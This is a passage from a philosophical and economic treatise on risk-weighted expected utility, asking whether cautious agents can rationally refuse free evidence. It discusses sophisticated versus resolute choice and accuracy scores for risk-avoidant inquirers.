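*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini 2001) extends Kreps's analysis to agents who sometimes prefer fewer options. The agent in their model behaves as if she had coherent beliefs about which preferences she will have later. Each preference she might have later satisfies expected utility theory, whereas an REU agent still weights outcomes by rank when she chooses later.

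Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain the wish for fewer options by temptation. In the morning, a woman would rather have a vegetarian lunch than a hamburger, but she knows that she will crave the hamburger at lunchtime. She therefore prefers a restaurant that doesn't serve one. Gul and Pesendorfer give each meal x a utility u(x), which is how she ranks it when she can commit to it, and a second number v(x) for how tempting it is. The value of a menu A is

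U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where both maxima range over the meals on the menu. At lunch she picks the meal with the highest u + v. The gap between its v and the highest v on the menu is her cost of self-control.

For example, let the vegetarian meal have u = 5 and v = 0, and the hamburger u = 2 and v = 2. A menu with only the vegetarian meal is worth 5, and one with only the hamburger is worth 2. If the menu has both, she picks the vegetarian meal, because its u + v is 5 and the hamburger's is 4, but resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 2, to 3. If the hamburger's v were 4 instead, she would pick the hamburger and the menu would be worth 2.

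In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, an option can hurt the agent even if she never takes it. An untaken option can't hurt an REU agent in that way, because she cares only about her outcome profile. Gul and Pesendorfer also keep the independence axiom, which REU gives up, and their agent's preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime.

The two kinds of agent can nevertheless look alike to someone who observes only which sets of options they prefer. With r(p) = p², the bet of +1 or −1 gives these values:

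| Test the agent will receive | She must decline | She must bet | She may choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 75 per cent reliable | 0 | −0.5 | −0.094 |
| 85 per cent reliable | 0 | −0.5 | +0.036 |

Without a test, the freedom to choose is as good as the better option, as it is for an agent with no uncertainty and no temptation. With the 75 per cent test, it is worse than having to decline and better than having to bet. Gul and Pesendorfer identify self-control by this pattern, but this agent has no temptation to resist, since she wants to bet after a good report and to decline after a bad one. With the 85 per cent test, the freedom to choose is better than either option alone, which is Kreps's preference for flexibility. Her attitudes to outcomes and to risk are the same in all three cases.

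Removing the information distinguishes the explanations. The REU agent then no longer wants the bet taken away, but the diner still wants the hamburger off the menu. This comparison follows from the two formulas and is not based on a published experiment.

Errors in reasoning can also make an agent want to lose an option. In an example from *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer 2024), an agent can do nothing, which is worth 0, or take a gamble that gains 20 in one of two equally likely states and loses 30 in the other. Good news should raise her probability for the favourable state to 9/16, below the 3/5 at which the gamble breaks even. But she overreacts, raises it to 5/8 and takes the gamble, whose expected utility is about −1.9, so she would be better off if she couldn't gamble. The REU agent, by contrast, has correct probabilities throughout, so teaching her to update properly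 would not help.

The agent in this literature most like the REU agent may be the one Robert Strotz described in the 1950s, whose preferences change from one period to the next and who wants to restrain her later self. In Strotz's model the preferences change because time passes, while the REU agent's ranking of her options changes because she learns something. Gul and Pesendorfer object that in a model like Strotz's, removing an option is never a clear improvement, because the earlier self gains and the later one loses. The lock on the betting account raises the same difficulty, since the agent values it at 0.094 before the report and at −0.125 after a good report.

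## How the result depends on planning over time

Before the 75 per cent test, the REU agent would pay to lock her betting account, but after a good report she would pay to unlock it. So far she has dealt with this conflict by sophisticated choice, which means she foresees that she will bet, dislikes the prospect this gives her, and refuses the test. An agent with the same utilities and risk function who handles the conflict differently may accept the test.

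Economists first studied such conflicts in choices without risk. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* starts with Strotz's consumer, who makes the best spending plan he can and later abandons it, then turns to an example from Peter Hammond. A man is wondering whether to try an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms him, and least like to become an addict. Once he has started, though, he will prefer to go on. If he is naive, he starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. If he is sophisticated, he realises that he wouldn't stop, so he never starts. If he is resolute, he starts and then stops, because that was his plan.

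The drug changes what the man wants, whereas the REU agent's ranking of betting and declining reverses only because she learns something.

### One test and four ways of choosing

The bet again pays +1 or −1 at even odds, declining pays 0, and r(p) = p². The sophisticated agent refuses the test because taking it and then betting if the report is good is worth −0.094 to her, while without the test she gets 0.

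A naive agent ranks plans at the start and assumes that she will carry out the best one. Her best plan, worth 0, is to decline the bet whatever the test reports, so she sees no harm in looking. But if the report is good, she then values the bet at 0.125 and takes it. She therefore ends up with the profile worth −0.094.

She may even pay for the test. Suppose she can also choose a milder bet that gains 0.3 or loses 0.15. Judged from the start, taking the milder bet after a good report is worth 0.007. This is her best plan, so the test is worth a small fee to her. But after a good report she values the milder bet at 0.103 and the original at 0.125, so she takes the original and has paid for a prospect that, at the start, she would have paid to avoid.

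When only the original bet is on offer, a resolute agent takes the test, gets the good report and declines the bet, as she planned. The test is therefore worth 0 to her. No free test could be worth less than 0 to her, because she can always plan to ignore it.

The remaining method works backwards and replaces each later stage with its REU. A good report leads to a choice worth 0.125, and a bad report leads to one worth 0. The agent therefore treats the test as an even chance of 0.125 or 0. This is worth 1/4 × 0.125 ≈ 0.031, so the agent accepts the test.

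| Way of choosing | What she does after a good report | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | Would bet, so she refuses the test | −0.094 |
| Naive | Bets, having planned to decline | 0 by her plan, −0.094 by what she does |
| Resolute | Declines, as planned | 0 |
| Backward-working | Bets | +0.031 |

The sophisticated agent and the backward-working one are easy to confuse because both start from the later choice and both would bet after a good report. The sophisticated agent uses her prediction that she would bet to work out her overall chances of winning, losing and getting 0, and then applies r once to the whole profile. The backward-working agent applies r first to the bet and then again to the report.

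### What working backwards costs

An agent who values prospects stage by stage gives up *reduction*, the assumption that a gamble over gambles is equivalent to the single gamble with the same final chances. But she keeps *compound independence*, which says that replacing one branch of a gamble with something she prefers always improves the whole. Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, notes that the two assumptions together, with continuity, imply expected utility theory, while either one alone is compatible with any preferences over simple gambles. An REU agent must therefore drop one of them, and the sophisticated agent drops compound independence and keeps reduction.

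Dropping reduction can lead an agent to avoid information even when she has nothing to decide. Suppose she wins a prize of 1 if at least one of two coin tosses lands heads. If she learns the result all at once, she has a 3/4 chance of the prize, worth 0.5625. If she sees the tosses one by one, heads on the first wins the prize, and tails leaves her an even chance of it, worth 0.25. Working backwards, she values the prospect at 0.25 + 1/4 × 0.75 = 0.4375. She would therefore give up as much as 0.125 to avoid seeing the first toss separately. By contrast, the sophisticated REU agent never had a reason to avoid information when there were only two prizes and the odds were known.

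The loss grows with the number of stages. If the same 3/4 chance is split into ten equal chances that she watches one at a time, its value falls to 0.16, and with a hundred it falls to 0.02. Each stage offers only a small chance of winning, and r(p) = p² makes small chances almost worthless. In *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, Dillenberger (2010) uses the term "gradual resolution premium" for the amount an agent would pay to have all the stages resolved at once. For a broad class of preferences, the right sequence of stages can bring the value of any gamble arbitrarily close to that of its worst prize.

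This dislike of piecemeal news is separate from a preference for learning the outcome earlier or later. Dillenberger gives the example of an anxious student who wants her exam grade as soon as possible but would rather wait for it than hear the mark for each question separately. In 1998, Simon Grant, Atsushi Kajii and Ben Polak connected preferences about when uncertainty is resolved with a liking or dislike of information for its own sake.

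With r(p) = p², the agent sometimes prefers to learn the outcome in stages. In another of Dillenberger's examples, she has an even chance of getting either a sure 1 or a gamble that pays 2 with a probability of about 71 per cent and otherwise 0. She values that gamble at 1, so if she first learns which of the two she has, the prospect is worth 1. If she learns everything at once, she faces a 15 per cent chance of 0, a 50 per cent chance of 1 and a 35 per cent chance of 2, which she values at about 0.85. No rank-dependent rule except expected utility favours learning everything at once in every case.

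According to Dillenberger, an agent who works backwards welcomes all free information exactly when she never prefers one-shot to gradual resolution. The coin tosses show that the agent with r(p) = p² fails this condition, so she must refuse some free information that she could act on. For instance, if the prize for winning the bet rises from 1 to 4, she values the bet at 0.25 without a test. With a 60 per cent test, she would value the bet at 0.8 after a good report and decline it after a bad one. Working backwards, she gives the good report a weight of 1/4 and values the test at 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.2, so she refuses it.

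The agent who works backwards refuses every test of this bet with a reliability between 0.5 and 0.632, whereas the sophisticated agent refuses those between 0.553 and 0.717. Working backwards therefore changes which tests an agent refuses, but she still refuses some. Her refusals below 0.553 make less sense, because there the test's report wouldn't change what she does.

In Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion, outcomes that fall short of a gamble's own value get extra weight, or reduced weight if the agent minds disappointment less than usual. An agent who gives them reduced weight never prefers one-shot resolution, so if she works backwards she never refuses free information, even though she violates independence. Wakker's argument doesn't apply to her because it assumes that accepting the information is the same as choosing the second mixture, which is true only for someone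 who respects reduction.

People seem to dislike piecemeal news. Dillenberger cites an experiment by Charles Bellemare and colleagues in which everyone committed to a fixed investment for three periods. Those who knew they would hear the result of each draw invested less than those who would hear only the final total, though neither group could change its investment along the way. In a 2007 study by Yoram Halevy, about 40 per cent of participants fitted a stage-by-stage valuation that departs from expected utility, and this group put a lower price on a gamble that resolved gradually. These findings make stage-by-stage valuation credible as a description of some people, but they don't show that it is a good way to decide whether to look at free information.

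Pettigrew considers a related question for expected-utility maximisers. The value of looking can be measured by what the agent now expects her later choice to bring, or by averaging how she will value that choice when she makes it. The two measures agree under Good's conditions, but they differ in an example that Pettigrew simplifies from Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now*. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in four directions, numbered 1 to 4. From a quick look, the agent learns only that the hand points in its true direction or in one of the two next to it. She can bet that the number is even or that it is odd, gaining 0.4 if she is right and losing 0.6 if she is wrong.

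Without looking, she declines both bets. If the hand is at 1 and she looks, her evidence leaves 4, 1 and 2 open, so she gives "even" a probability of 2/3, bets on it and loses. Wherever the hand is, looking leads her to the losing bet. On the disputed view of evidence behind the example, she can't correct for this, because she can't tell exactly what her evidence is. Yet after looking she will always value her bet at about +0.07. Pettigrew concludes that she should decide whether to look using her present view of the later choice, since she knows now that she will lose 0.6 if she looks.

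The REU agent who bets after a good report isn't misjudging the odds in this way, so the clock example doesn't refute the backward-working method. But it does undermine the idea that an agent should automatically value a future choice as she will value it when she makes it.

### The case for keeping to a plan

McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book. In a phrase that Lotito quotes, the resolute agent treats her first evaluation as "dispositive of evaluation in the future", which means she sticks to it even if she would later prefer to do something else. The attraction is practical, since in Hammond's example the resolute man gets the outcome he likes best and the sophisticated man gets only his second choice. A resolute REU agent never pays for a lock or for ignorance. By the standard both use at the start, she always does at least as well as a sophisticated agent, because she can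 carry out every plan the sophisticated agent can, and some that the sophisticated agent can't.

In McClennen's version, the agent knowingly acts against her later preference. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) offers a way to keep to the plan without doing so. If an agent's preferences violate independence, a risk she has run still matters to her later choices even though it didn't materialise. After a good report, then, the REU agent still takes into account the 50% chance she had of getting a bad report and ending up with 0. With that chance included, the whole profile is worth 0 if she declines and −0.094 if she bets, so she prefers to decline.

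The drawback is that her choice can depend on something that can no longer happen. Suppose everything is the same except that a bad report would have brought her an automatic gain of 1. After a good report, betting now completes a profile worth 0.53 and declining completes one worth 0.25, so she bets. She chooses differently than before, even though she has the same report, odds and options.

Many decision theorists find this hard to accept. They think an agent should consider only what is still possible, a condition that this literature calls *consequentialism* (unrelated to the moral theory of that name). Hammond argued that an agent who meets this condition, and whose plans always agree with her later preferences, must maximise expected utility, at least if she also judges plans by their outcome profiles. An REU agent therefore has to give up at least one of these three conditions. The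 sophisticated agent gives up the agreement between plans and later preferences, the backward-working agent stops judging plans by their outcome profiles, and Machina's agent gives up consequentialism.

### A principle for resolute agents

Ye generalizes the advantage of resoluteness. Suppose an agent can choose between two free experiments before a decision and is certain that, whichever she chooses, she will follow the plan that was best beforehand among those it makes available. She should then prefer the more informative experiment. This principle applies to any such pair of experiments, while Good's theorem only compares running a free experiment with not running one.

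In the series of 70 per cent tests, the sophisticated agent would take one test, or three, but would pay to avoid having exactly two. For the resolute agent, one or two tests are worth 0, because she plans not to bet in either case. Three are worth 0.003 and four are worth 0.024. More information never lowers the value of her position, as Blackwell's ordering requires.

Ye doesn't require the agent to be sure that she will update her beliefs correctly. It is enough if a device will carry out her original plan without further thought from her. This extends the principle to the unmarked clock. A resolute agent can look at it and decline both bets, so looking leaves her no worse off. Ye adds a case in which she identifies her evidence correctly 80 per cent of the time and otherwise mistakes it for what she would have seen with the hand one place further round. Betting in line with her updated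 beliefs then has an expected value of −0.4, while always betting the opposite way has an expected value of +0.2. A resolute agent would therefore be glad to look, and would then bet against her updated beliefs.

Ahmed and Salow respond to the same difficulties by replacing "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Ye states this advice as the rule that, for "any question", a rational agent lets the true answer guide what she does if she is free to. Looking first is rational only when it is a way of letting the answer guide her.

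A sophisticated REU agent who takes the 75 per cent test can't choose in advance how she will respond to the report. She will bet if it is good and decline if it is bad, whether or not she likes that plan now. Suppose instead that she could leave sealed instructions with a broker, who would read the report and follow them. She could tell him to bet only after a good report, or never to bet. Because she could choose the second instruction, the offer couldn't be worth less than 0 to her. It also gives her what Ahmed and Salow's principle recommends without leaving the decision to her later preferences.

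Ye objects that the principle does not cover evidence like the look at the clock, because Ahmed and Salow require the possible answers to a question to exclude one another. This objection is fair, and Ye's own principle does cover such evidence. Ye also objects that the advice is too weak even for an expected-utility maximiser, because someone who acts at once can claim that her action depends on the answer to a question she can already answer, such as whether a double-headed coin would land heads.

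The second complaint seems to depend on reading "any question" as "some question or other". If the phrase means "every question", acting at once breaks the rule whenever a free and informative answer is available. The two principles are then closer than Ye suggests, since both rest on the idea that an agent can't lose by having more plans if she can choose freely among them.

### Why follow a plan one no longer prefers?

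After a good report, the resolute agent has a 75 per cent chance of winning. She can still bet or decline, and by her own risk function betting is worth 0.125 and declining 0. She planned to decline in order to avoid a profile that included a half chance of a bad report. She now knows that there was no bad report, so it is unclear why she should stick to the plan. The philosophers Teddy Seidenfeld and Patrick Maher hold that an agent in her position should ignore her earlier plan and treat the decision as if it were the first she had ever faced. Maher argues that resoluteness is irrational because it sometimes requires people to choose against their preferences. Ye, who stays neutral, thinks that most writers on the value of evidence side with the sophisticated view.

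Defenders of resoluteness can answer that the agent already considered this report when she made her plan, and decided that declining would be the best response to it. It is strange to think "if the report is good, decline" is the best policy and then drop it because the report is good. Machina, McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier also argue that sophisticated agents make dominated choices that resolute agents avoid.

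Johanna Thoma made a different argument in 2019. As Ye summarises it, resoluteness lets risk-averse agents align their single choices with their long-run preferences. In the betting example, with r(p) = p², one round of taking the 75 per cent test and betting after a good report is worth −0.094, but a hundred independent rounds, judged as a single plan, are worth about +21. This is because gains and losses largely offset one another over the hundred rounds, so the total is unlikely to be far from its average of 25. An agent who made her plan before the first round and stuck to it would take every test and bet after every good report.

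But this also creates a difficulty for resoluteness. An agent who starts planning with one round left resolves to decline the bet after a good report, while an agent who started a hundred rounds ago and has reached the last round resolves to take it. If an agent should follow the plan that was best when she started, we need to know when that was. Sophisticated choice avoids this question because it depends only on her present preferences and her predictions.

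Ye cites Buchak's discussion of the dispute in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* for the thought that it may depend on what an agent is. If a person is a series of momentary selves with separate interests, it is hard to see why a later self should follow an earlier one's plan, whereas a single agent who extends through time can have a plan that remains hers throughout. In a 2015 reply to critics, Buchak suggested that resoluteness fits better with the view of a person as a single agent.

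Buchak's account of faith depends on the momentary picture, or at least on a sophisticated agent. The woman who trusts her friend refuses the third party's report because a bad report would stop her from telling the secret. If she were resolute, she could listen to the report and tell the secret anyway. Her prospect would be worth 8.1 with or without the report, so she would have no reason to avoid it. Buchak could still say that such a person may act without looking for more evidence, but she could no longer explain why it can be better not to look.

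### Whether resoluteness saves the value of information or assumes it

An expected-utility maximiser doesn't need special resolve to stick to her plan. Under Good's conditions, the plan still looks best once she has the answer, so she would follow it even if she forgot it and chose afresh. Good's theorem is interesting largely because it starts from an agent who simply does what seems best at each moment, and shows that she can expect to do at least as well with free evidence as without it.

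The REU agent can't always trust herself in this way, but assuming that she is resolute guarantees that she can. If she is certain to follow the available plan she now judges best, adding plans to her options can't make her worse off, whatever standard she uses to judge them. This reasoning doesn't depend on her risk function. Nor does it depend on her ability to learn from evidence, as the bettor who does well by defying her updated beliefs shows. Ye's principle is therefore true, but it can't reassure anyone who doubts that REU agents should or could be resolute.

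Resolute choice can also restore very little of the information's value. The resolute agent doesn't object to the 75 per cent test because she will ignore its result. She therefore gains nothing from a report that would be worth 0.25 to an expected-utility maximiser.

The test harms the sophisticated agent only through the choice it will lead her to make. A resolute agent with independent reasons to keep to her plans can therefore answer the charge that REU makes her fear free evidence, but she needs to be very sure that she will keep to them. If there is even a one in ten chance that her resolve will fail after a good report, the 75 per cent test is worth −0.023 to her, and she should refuse it as the sophisticated agent does.

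## Whether the pursuit of accurate beliefs still requires looking

The agent who refuses the 75 per cent test makes the best choice by her own standards, but she passes up a free chance to learn something about the bet. Even someone who accepts her refusal as a practical decision may feel that she fails as an inquirer. Buchak's 2010 paper allows for this view by distinguishing instrumental rationality, pursuing one's goals well, from epistemic rationality, believing well. She argues that the two can conflict even for someone with unlimited time and attention. A defender of REU could then say that avoiding free evidence is sometimes sensible in practice but always an epistemic failing.

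Campbell-Moore and Salow reject this fallback position. They argue that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, then even an agent who cares only about accurate beliefs should sometimes avoid free evidence. This doesn't follow immediately from the practical result, because one can't simply relabel Allais's prizes as amounts of accuracy. One can choose the probabilities and payoffs in his lotteries separately, but the accuracy of an agent's beliefs after she learns something depends on her new probabilities, which depend on her present ones.

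### Scoring a credence

An agent's credence in a claim is the probability she gives it. The credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. Suppose a historian is 65 per cent confident that a letter is genuine. If we measured her error by the plain distance between her credence and the truth, she could lower her expected error by becoming certain that the letter is genuine, without learning anything new.

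The usual remedy is to square the distance. If the historian adopted credence x, she would expect a squared error of 0.65 × (1 − x)² + 0.35 × x², which is smallest when x is 0.65. She therefore expects her own credence to do better than any other. Philosophers call a score with this feature *strictly proper*. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is minus the squared error, so a perfect score is 0.

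Campbell-Moore and Salow give two common reasons for thinking that a rational agent should rate her own credence best. If she expected some other credence to be more accurate, her attitudes would conflict, much like those of someone who believes a contradiction. She would also have a reason to switch to the other credence without any new evidence, which seems irrational.

### Oddie's theorem

Suppose the historian can have the ink tested for free. A favourable result would raise her credence from 0.65 to 0.70, an unfavourable one would lower it to 0.60, and the two are equally likely. Without the test, she expects a squared error of 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. With it, she expects 0.21 after a favourable result and 0.24 after an unfavourable one. These average 0.225, so the test slightly improves her expected accuracy.

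Graham Oddie proved in 1997 that if an agent updates by conditional probability and measures accuracy with a strictly proper score, free evidence never lowers her expected accuracy, and raises it whenever the evidence might change her credence. This is the epistemic counterpart of Good's theorem. It is compatible with the idea that she should rate her own credence best, although Pettigrew notes that people often think the two conflict. She rates her credence above any other single credence, but looking at the evidence will give her different credences in different circumstances.

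True evidence can still make credences less accurate, just as it can make practical decisions worse. In Pettigrew's example, someone gives sun a probability of 10 per cent, wind 40 per cent and rain 50 per cent. It is sunny, but she learns only that it is sunny or windy. Her credence in sun doubles to 20 per cent, but her credence in wind rises to 80 per cent, and her Brier score gets worse. Oddie's theorem guarantees only that such setbacks don't outweigh the improvements on average.

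### A score for cautious agents

Suppose the historian is risk-avoidant, with r(p) = p², and judges credences by their risk-weighted accuracy. Under the Brier score, keeping her credence of 0.65 is worth −0.4225 + 0.65² × 0.30 ≈ −0.296 to her. A credence of 0.5 is safer because it scores −0.25 whether or not the letter is genuine. She prefers it, just as she would prefer a sure 5 to a coin flip between 10 and 0.

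If she started at 0.9, she would think 0.81 the best credence to have. Once she had adopted 0.81, she would prefer 0.66, and from there 0.5, so she would abandon her original opinion without learning anything.

Campbell-Moore and Salow conclude that a risk-avoidant agent needs a different score, under which her own credence has the highest risk-weighted expected accuracy. For r(p) = p² they divide the squared error by the larger of x and 1 − x, so the score for a credence x is

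−(v − x)² / max{x, 1 − x}

where v is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. To see that this works, suppose she is confident to degree p, where p is above 1/2, and considers adopting some credence x of at least 1/2. She would score −x if the claim were false and −(1 − x)²/x if it were true, so adopting x is worth −x + p²(2 − 1/x) to her. This is highest when x = p, where it comes to −2p(1 − p). No credence below 1/2 does as well.

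Other risk functions require different scores. Campbell-Moore and Salow cite unpublished work by Adam Bjorndahl and Ben Levinstein on how to construct such a score for almost any risk function r.

### The ink test again

To work out whether the cautious historian should have the ink tested, we use Campbell-Moore and Salow's numerical example and add the letter and the ink test. The last column shows how much weight she gives each possibility before the test.

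| Test result | Letter | Probability | Score without test | Score with test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Forged | 0.15 | −0.650 | −0.700 | 0.2775 |
| Unfavourable | Forged | 0.20 | −0.650 | −0.600 | 0.3000 |
| Unfavourable | Genuine | 0.30 | −0.188 | −0.267 | 0.3000 |
| Favourable | Genuine | 0.35 | −0.188 | −0.129 | 0.1225 |

Avoiding the test is worth −0.455 to her and taking it is worth −0.470, so she should avoid it, even though it is free and she cares only about being right about the letter.

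The test misleads her in the first and third rows. The first row matters most because being more confident that a forged letter is genuine is her worst outcome, and its weight is nearly twice its probability. The best outcome, in the last row, has a weight of about a third of its probability.

This also follows from the formula for REU as the average minus half the expected gap between two draws. With this score, her average accuracy is −0.35 whether or not she takes the test. But the test spreads her possible scores further apart, raising the expected gap from 0.21 to 0.24, so it lowers her REU.

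Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that for every differentiable risk-avoidant r, and every score that meets three conditions, there is a case in which avoiding the evidence has higher risk-weighted expected accuracy than looking at it. The conditions are that moving towards the truth never lowers the score, that the score treats truth and falsity alike, and that an agent with that r always rates her own credence strictly best.

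Their proof compares both options with a third, in which the historian adopts a credence of 0.70 without looking. This is worse than keeping 0.65, because she rates her own credence best. Taking the test is worse still. It differs from a fixed 0.70 only if the result is unfavourable, when she would drop to 0.60. Before the test, the two unfavourable rows have equal weight, so "genuine" gets a share of 0.5 within them. Someone who was 70 per cent confident would give "genuine" a weight of only 0.7² = 0.49, and that person would still prefer 0.70 to 0.60, again because people rate their own credence best. A share of 0.5 favours the higher credence even more, so, judged before the test, dropping to 0.60 is worse than staying at 0.70. With the score above, keeping 0.65 is worth −0.455, adopting 0.70 without looking is worth −0.459, and taking the test is worth −0.470.

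### Weak evidence is the kind she avoids

Suppose a test is equally likely to raise or lower the historian's credence of 0.65 by the same amount. The table shows what different tests are worth to her. The last column gives the gain in expected Brier score for a risk-neutral historian, who measures accuracy on a different scale, so only the signs are comparable.

| Possible new credences | Value with r(p) = p² | Value for a risk-neutral historian |
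|---|---|---|
| 0.64 or 0.66 | −0.003 | +0.0001 |
| 0.60 or 0.70 | −0.015 | +0.0025 |
| 0.50 or 0.80 | −0.030 | +0.0225 |
| 0.45 or 0.85 | +0.013 | +0.0400 |
| 0.30 or 1.00 | +0.200 | +0.1225 |

The cautious historian avoids every test that would move her credence by less than about 0.19. She always welcomes conclusive evidence, since it would give her a perfect score whatever the truth is.

In the practical case, the agent refused only tests of middling reliability, and very weak evidence did no harm because it couldn't change what she did. When the agent's aim is accurate beliefs, even very weak evidence can do harm, because any relevant evidence changes her credence at least a little. Campbell-Moore and Salow show that an agent whose credence isn't exactly 1/2 should avoid any evidence that would leave her credence close enough to its initial value.

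When the shift is d and the cautious historian's credence stays at or above 1/2, looking is worth d² − 0.35d to her. For very weak evidence, this is a small harm. It approaches zero as d does, but more slowly than the risk-neutral historian's gain, which is d².

### Must an inquirer care about accuracy in this way?

A defender of Buchak's fallback could reject a premise behind this result by denying that epistemic norms apply to actions at all. These norms apply most naturally to beliefs and ways of forming them, and Pettigrew notes that epistemologists have usually treated decisions about what to investigate as practical. Campbell-Moore and Salow answer that we criticise people as inquirers for what they do, for example when they consult only one kind of source. Denying the premise can't save the fallback anyway, because if no epistemic norm applies to looking, there is no epistemic duty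 to look.

A more promising response is to deny that accuracy is what matters. Some philosophers object to judging *beliefs* by their consequences for accuracy. Suppose your evidence weakly supports a claim, and someone powerful promises to reveal the truth about it later if you ignore the evidence now and adopt a credence of 0.5. Doing so would make you more accurate in the long run, but 0.5 hardly seems the rational credence to have. Campbell-Moore and Salow reply that judging actions this way looks sensible. If a quick test would destroy the only sample and rule out a better test later, a good inquirer waits for the better test.

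But accuracy may not be the only epistemic good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* lists philosophers who also value wisdom, understanding or a love of truth for their own sake. Someone might say that a lover of truth looks even when doing so is likely to make her beliefs less accurate. This would restore a duty to look in every case only if the other value always outweighed the loss of accuracy, which would need an argument.

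In the historian's case, we have also counted only her accuracy about the letter. If she takes the test, she also learns its result, and her credence in a favourable result was only 0.5 beforehand. By the same score, learning the result improves her accuracy about it from −0.5 to 0, whether or not it is favourable. If we simply add the two scores, she should take the test as long as accuracy about the result has more than 3 per cent of the weight given to accuracy about the letter.

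Campbell-Moore and Salow set aside how to combine accuracy about different claims. They can reply that many facts have no epistemic importance of their own, such as the number of blades of grass on a lawn, and that the result of an ink test may be one of them. That is plausible, but then the case shows only that free evidence can be bad for someone who cares about one particular question. It leaves open how often such evidence is bad for someone who is also modestly curious about everything else.

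### Keeping caution out of epistemology

Another response is that an agent's attitude to risk affects how she should act but is irrelevant to judging her as an inquirer. If so, we should judge her by expected accuracy, measured with a proper score such as Brier's, and Oddie's theorem again implies that she is required to look.

Campbell-Moore and Salow offer two reasons against this. First, for Buchak, the risk function describes how an agent pursues her goals, whatever they are, so it should still apply when the goal is accuracy. Second, they think practical and epistemic norms should agree for someone who wants only accurate beliefs. If her caution affected only the practical norms, she should avoid the ink test under those norms but take it under the epistemic ones.

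The second reason has some force, but Buchak's defender began by accepting that the two kinds of norm can conflict. She might accept a conflict here too, because epistemic norms are the same for everyone, however cautious. But she can't leave out the risk function when weighing outcomes and keep a score designed for cautious agents. Campbell-Moore and Salow point out that the duty to look fails on that combination too. The historian's average score would be −0.35 with or without the test, so she would have no epistemic reason to take it.

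She would still avoid the test if we kept the Brier score and let her caution affect how she weighs outcomes. Avoiding it would then be worth −0.296 and taking it −0.303. She would also want to lower her credence to 0.5.

### When several scores are acceptable

The remaining premise is that the score must suit the agent's risk function. Pettigrew showed in a 2016 book that for many pairs of risk functions, including r(p) = p and r(p) = p², no single score makes two agents, one with each function, both rate their own credences strictly best. So cautious and risk-neutral agents must pursue accuracy in somewhat different senses. A referee suggested to Campbell-Moore and Salow that this might be a problem for REU itself, since part of its appeal was that it separated an agent's attitude to risk from how much she values outcomes.

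Campbell-Moore and Salow consider several views about what fixes the score. On one view, each risk function has exactly one correct score. On another, each agent may choose among the scores that suit her. A more permissive view allows her to do whatever is best by *any* suitable score. The cautious historian is still not permitted to take the ink test on this view, because taking it is not best by any suitable score. Only a view that also lets the agent use someone else's risk function makes looking permissible in every case. She can then always borrow a risk-neutral one, though she is not required to look.

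One could also require only that an agent rate her own credence at least as high as any other. Suppose a credence scores 0 if it is on the right side of 1/2, −1 if it is on the wrong side and −0.75 if it is exactly 1/2. With r(p) = p², no agent would rate another credence above her own, but every agent would be indifferent between 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. Under this score, the ink test would make no difference to the historian's accuracy.

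With this weaker requirement, Campbell-Moore and Salow can show only that looking is no better than avoiding in some cases. But with such scores the risk-neutral agent may look but often need not, so the two agents differ less clearly. Campbell-Moore and Salow consider six combinations of views about which scores and risk functions are acceptable and how to combine their results. Allowing caution definitely affects whether one must or may look in three of these combinations, very probably does in two, and does not in one. The argument therefore holds in most versions, though it is less decisive than the original theorem.

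### Planning to ignore what one learns

All these calculations assume that the historian updates by conditional probability. The usual arguments that this method is best for accuracy rely on expected values, so they may not apply to a cautious agent. Campbell-Moore and Salow's theorem supports the method from much weaker assumptions. An updating method must not make large jumps in response to small differences in the starting probabilities, and it must leave her opinion alone when she learns what she already knew. It must also respond to relevant evidence and not make her doubt a claim that was very probable whatever she might learn.

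Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020), in *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*, ask how a cautious agent should update her credences. They argue that if she has just learned something and considers only the possibilities that remain, she should judge the credence given by conditional probability to be the most accurate. For r(p) = p² and other powers of p, this follows even if she doesn't rescale her remaining probabilities to add up to 1. For other risk functions she has to rescale either the probabilities or r, because otherwise whether she plans to accept a friend's bet on a fair coin, if offered, could depend on how likely the friend is to offer it. They admit that rescaling the probabilities comes close to assuming the conclusion, and aren't sure that rescaling r avoids the problem.

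The answer is different if the agent chooses a complete plan before learning anything. For example, an agent with r(p) = p² and a credence of 0.75 might be equally likely to receive evidence supporting 0.70 or 0.80. Campbell-Moore and Salow show that her best plan is then to stay at 0.75 whatever she learns. In most cases, a cautious agent's best plan differs in some way from updating by conditional probability.

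They deny that she should carry out such a plan. Once she knows the evidence, she will rate the credence it supports above the one she planned to have, just as the ticket holder in Allais's lotteries prefers the riskier option once she knows her ticket is among the first eleven. On their view, she has no reason to follow a plan now just because it looked best earlier. This answer depends on rejecting resolute choice, which they find implausible but don't discuss at length.

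Ye takes no position on whether a rational agent must be resolute, but considers how free evidence affects the accuracy of an agent who is. Free evidence gives her more plans to choose from, where a plan specifies which credences to have in which circumstances. If she is certain to follow the plan that was best before she received the evidence, having more plans to choose from can't make her prospects for accuracy worse. This argument doesn't require a strictly proper score or expected utility theory, so it covers cases that Oddie's theorem doesn't.

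The argument is valid, but it gives little support to Buchak's fallback. The agent with a credence of 0.75 can look at the evidence safely only because she will ignore it, so looking does not make her more accurate. Resoluteness also requires more of her here than it did with the bet, when she could accept that a good report made winning 75 per cent likely and still decline to bet. She would now have to keep a credence of 0.75 while holding evidence that supports 0.80, and people who think she has an epistemic duty to look would presumably object to that too.

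## Whether refusing information counts against the rules

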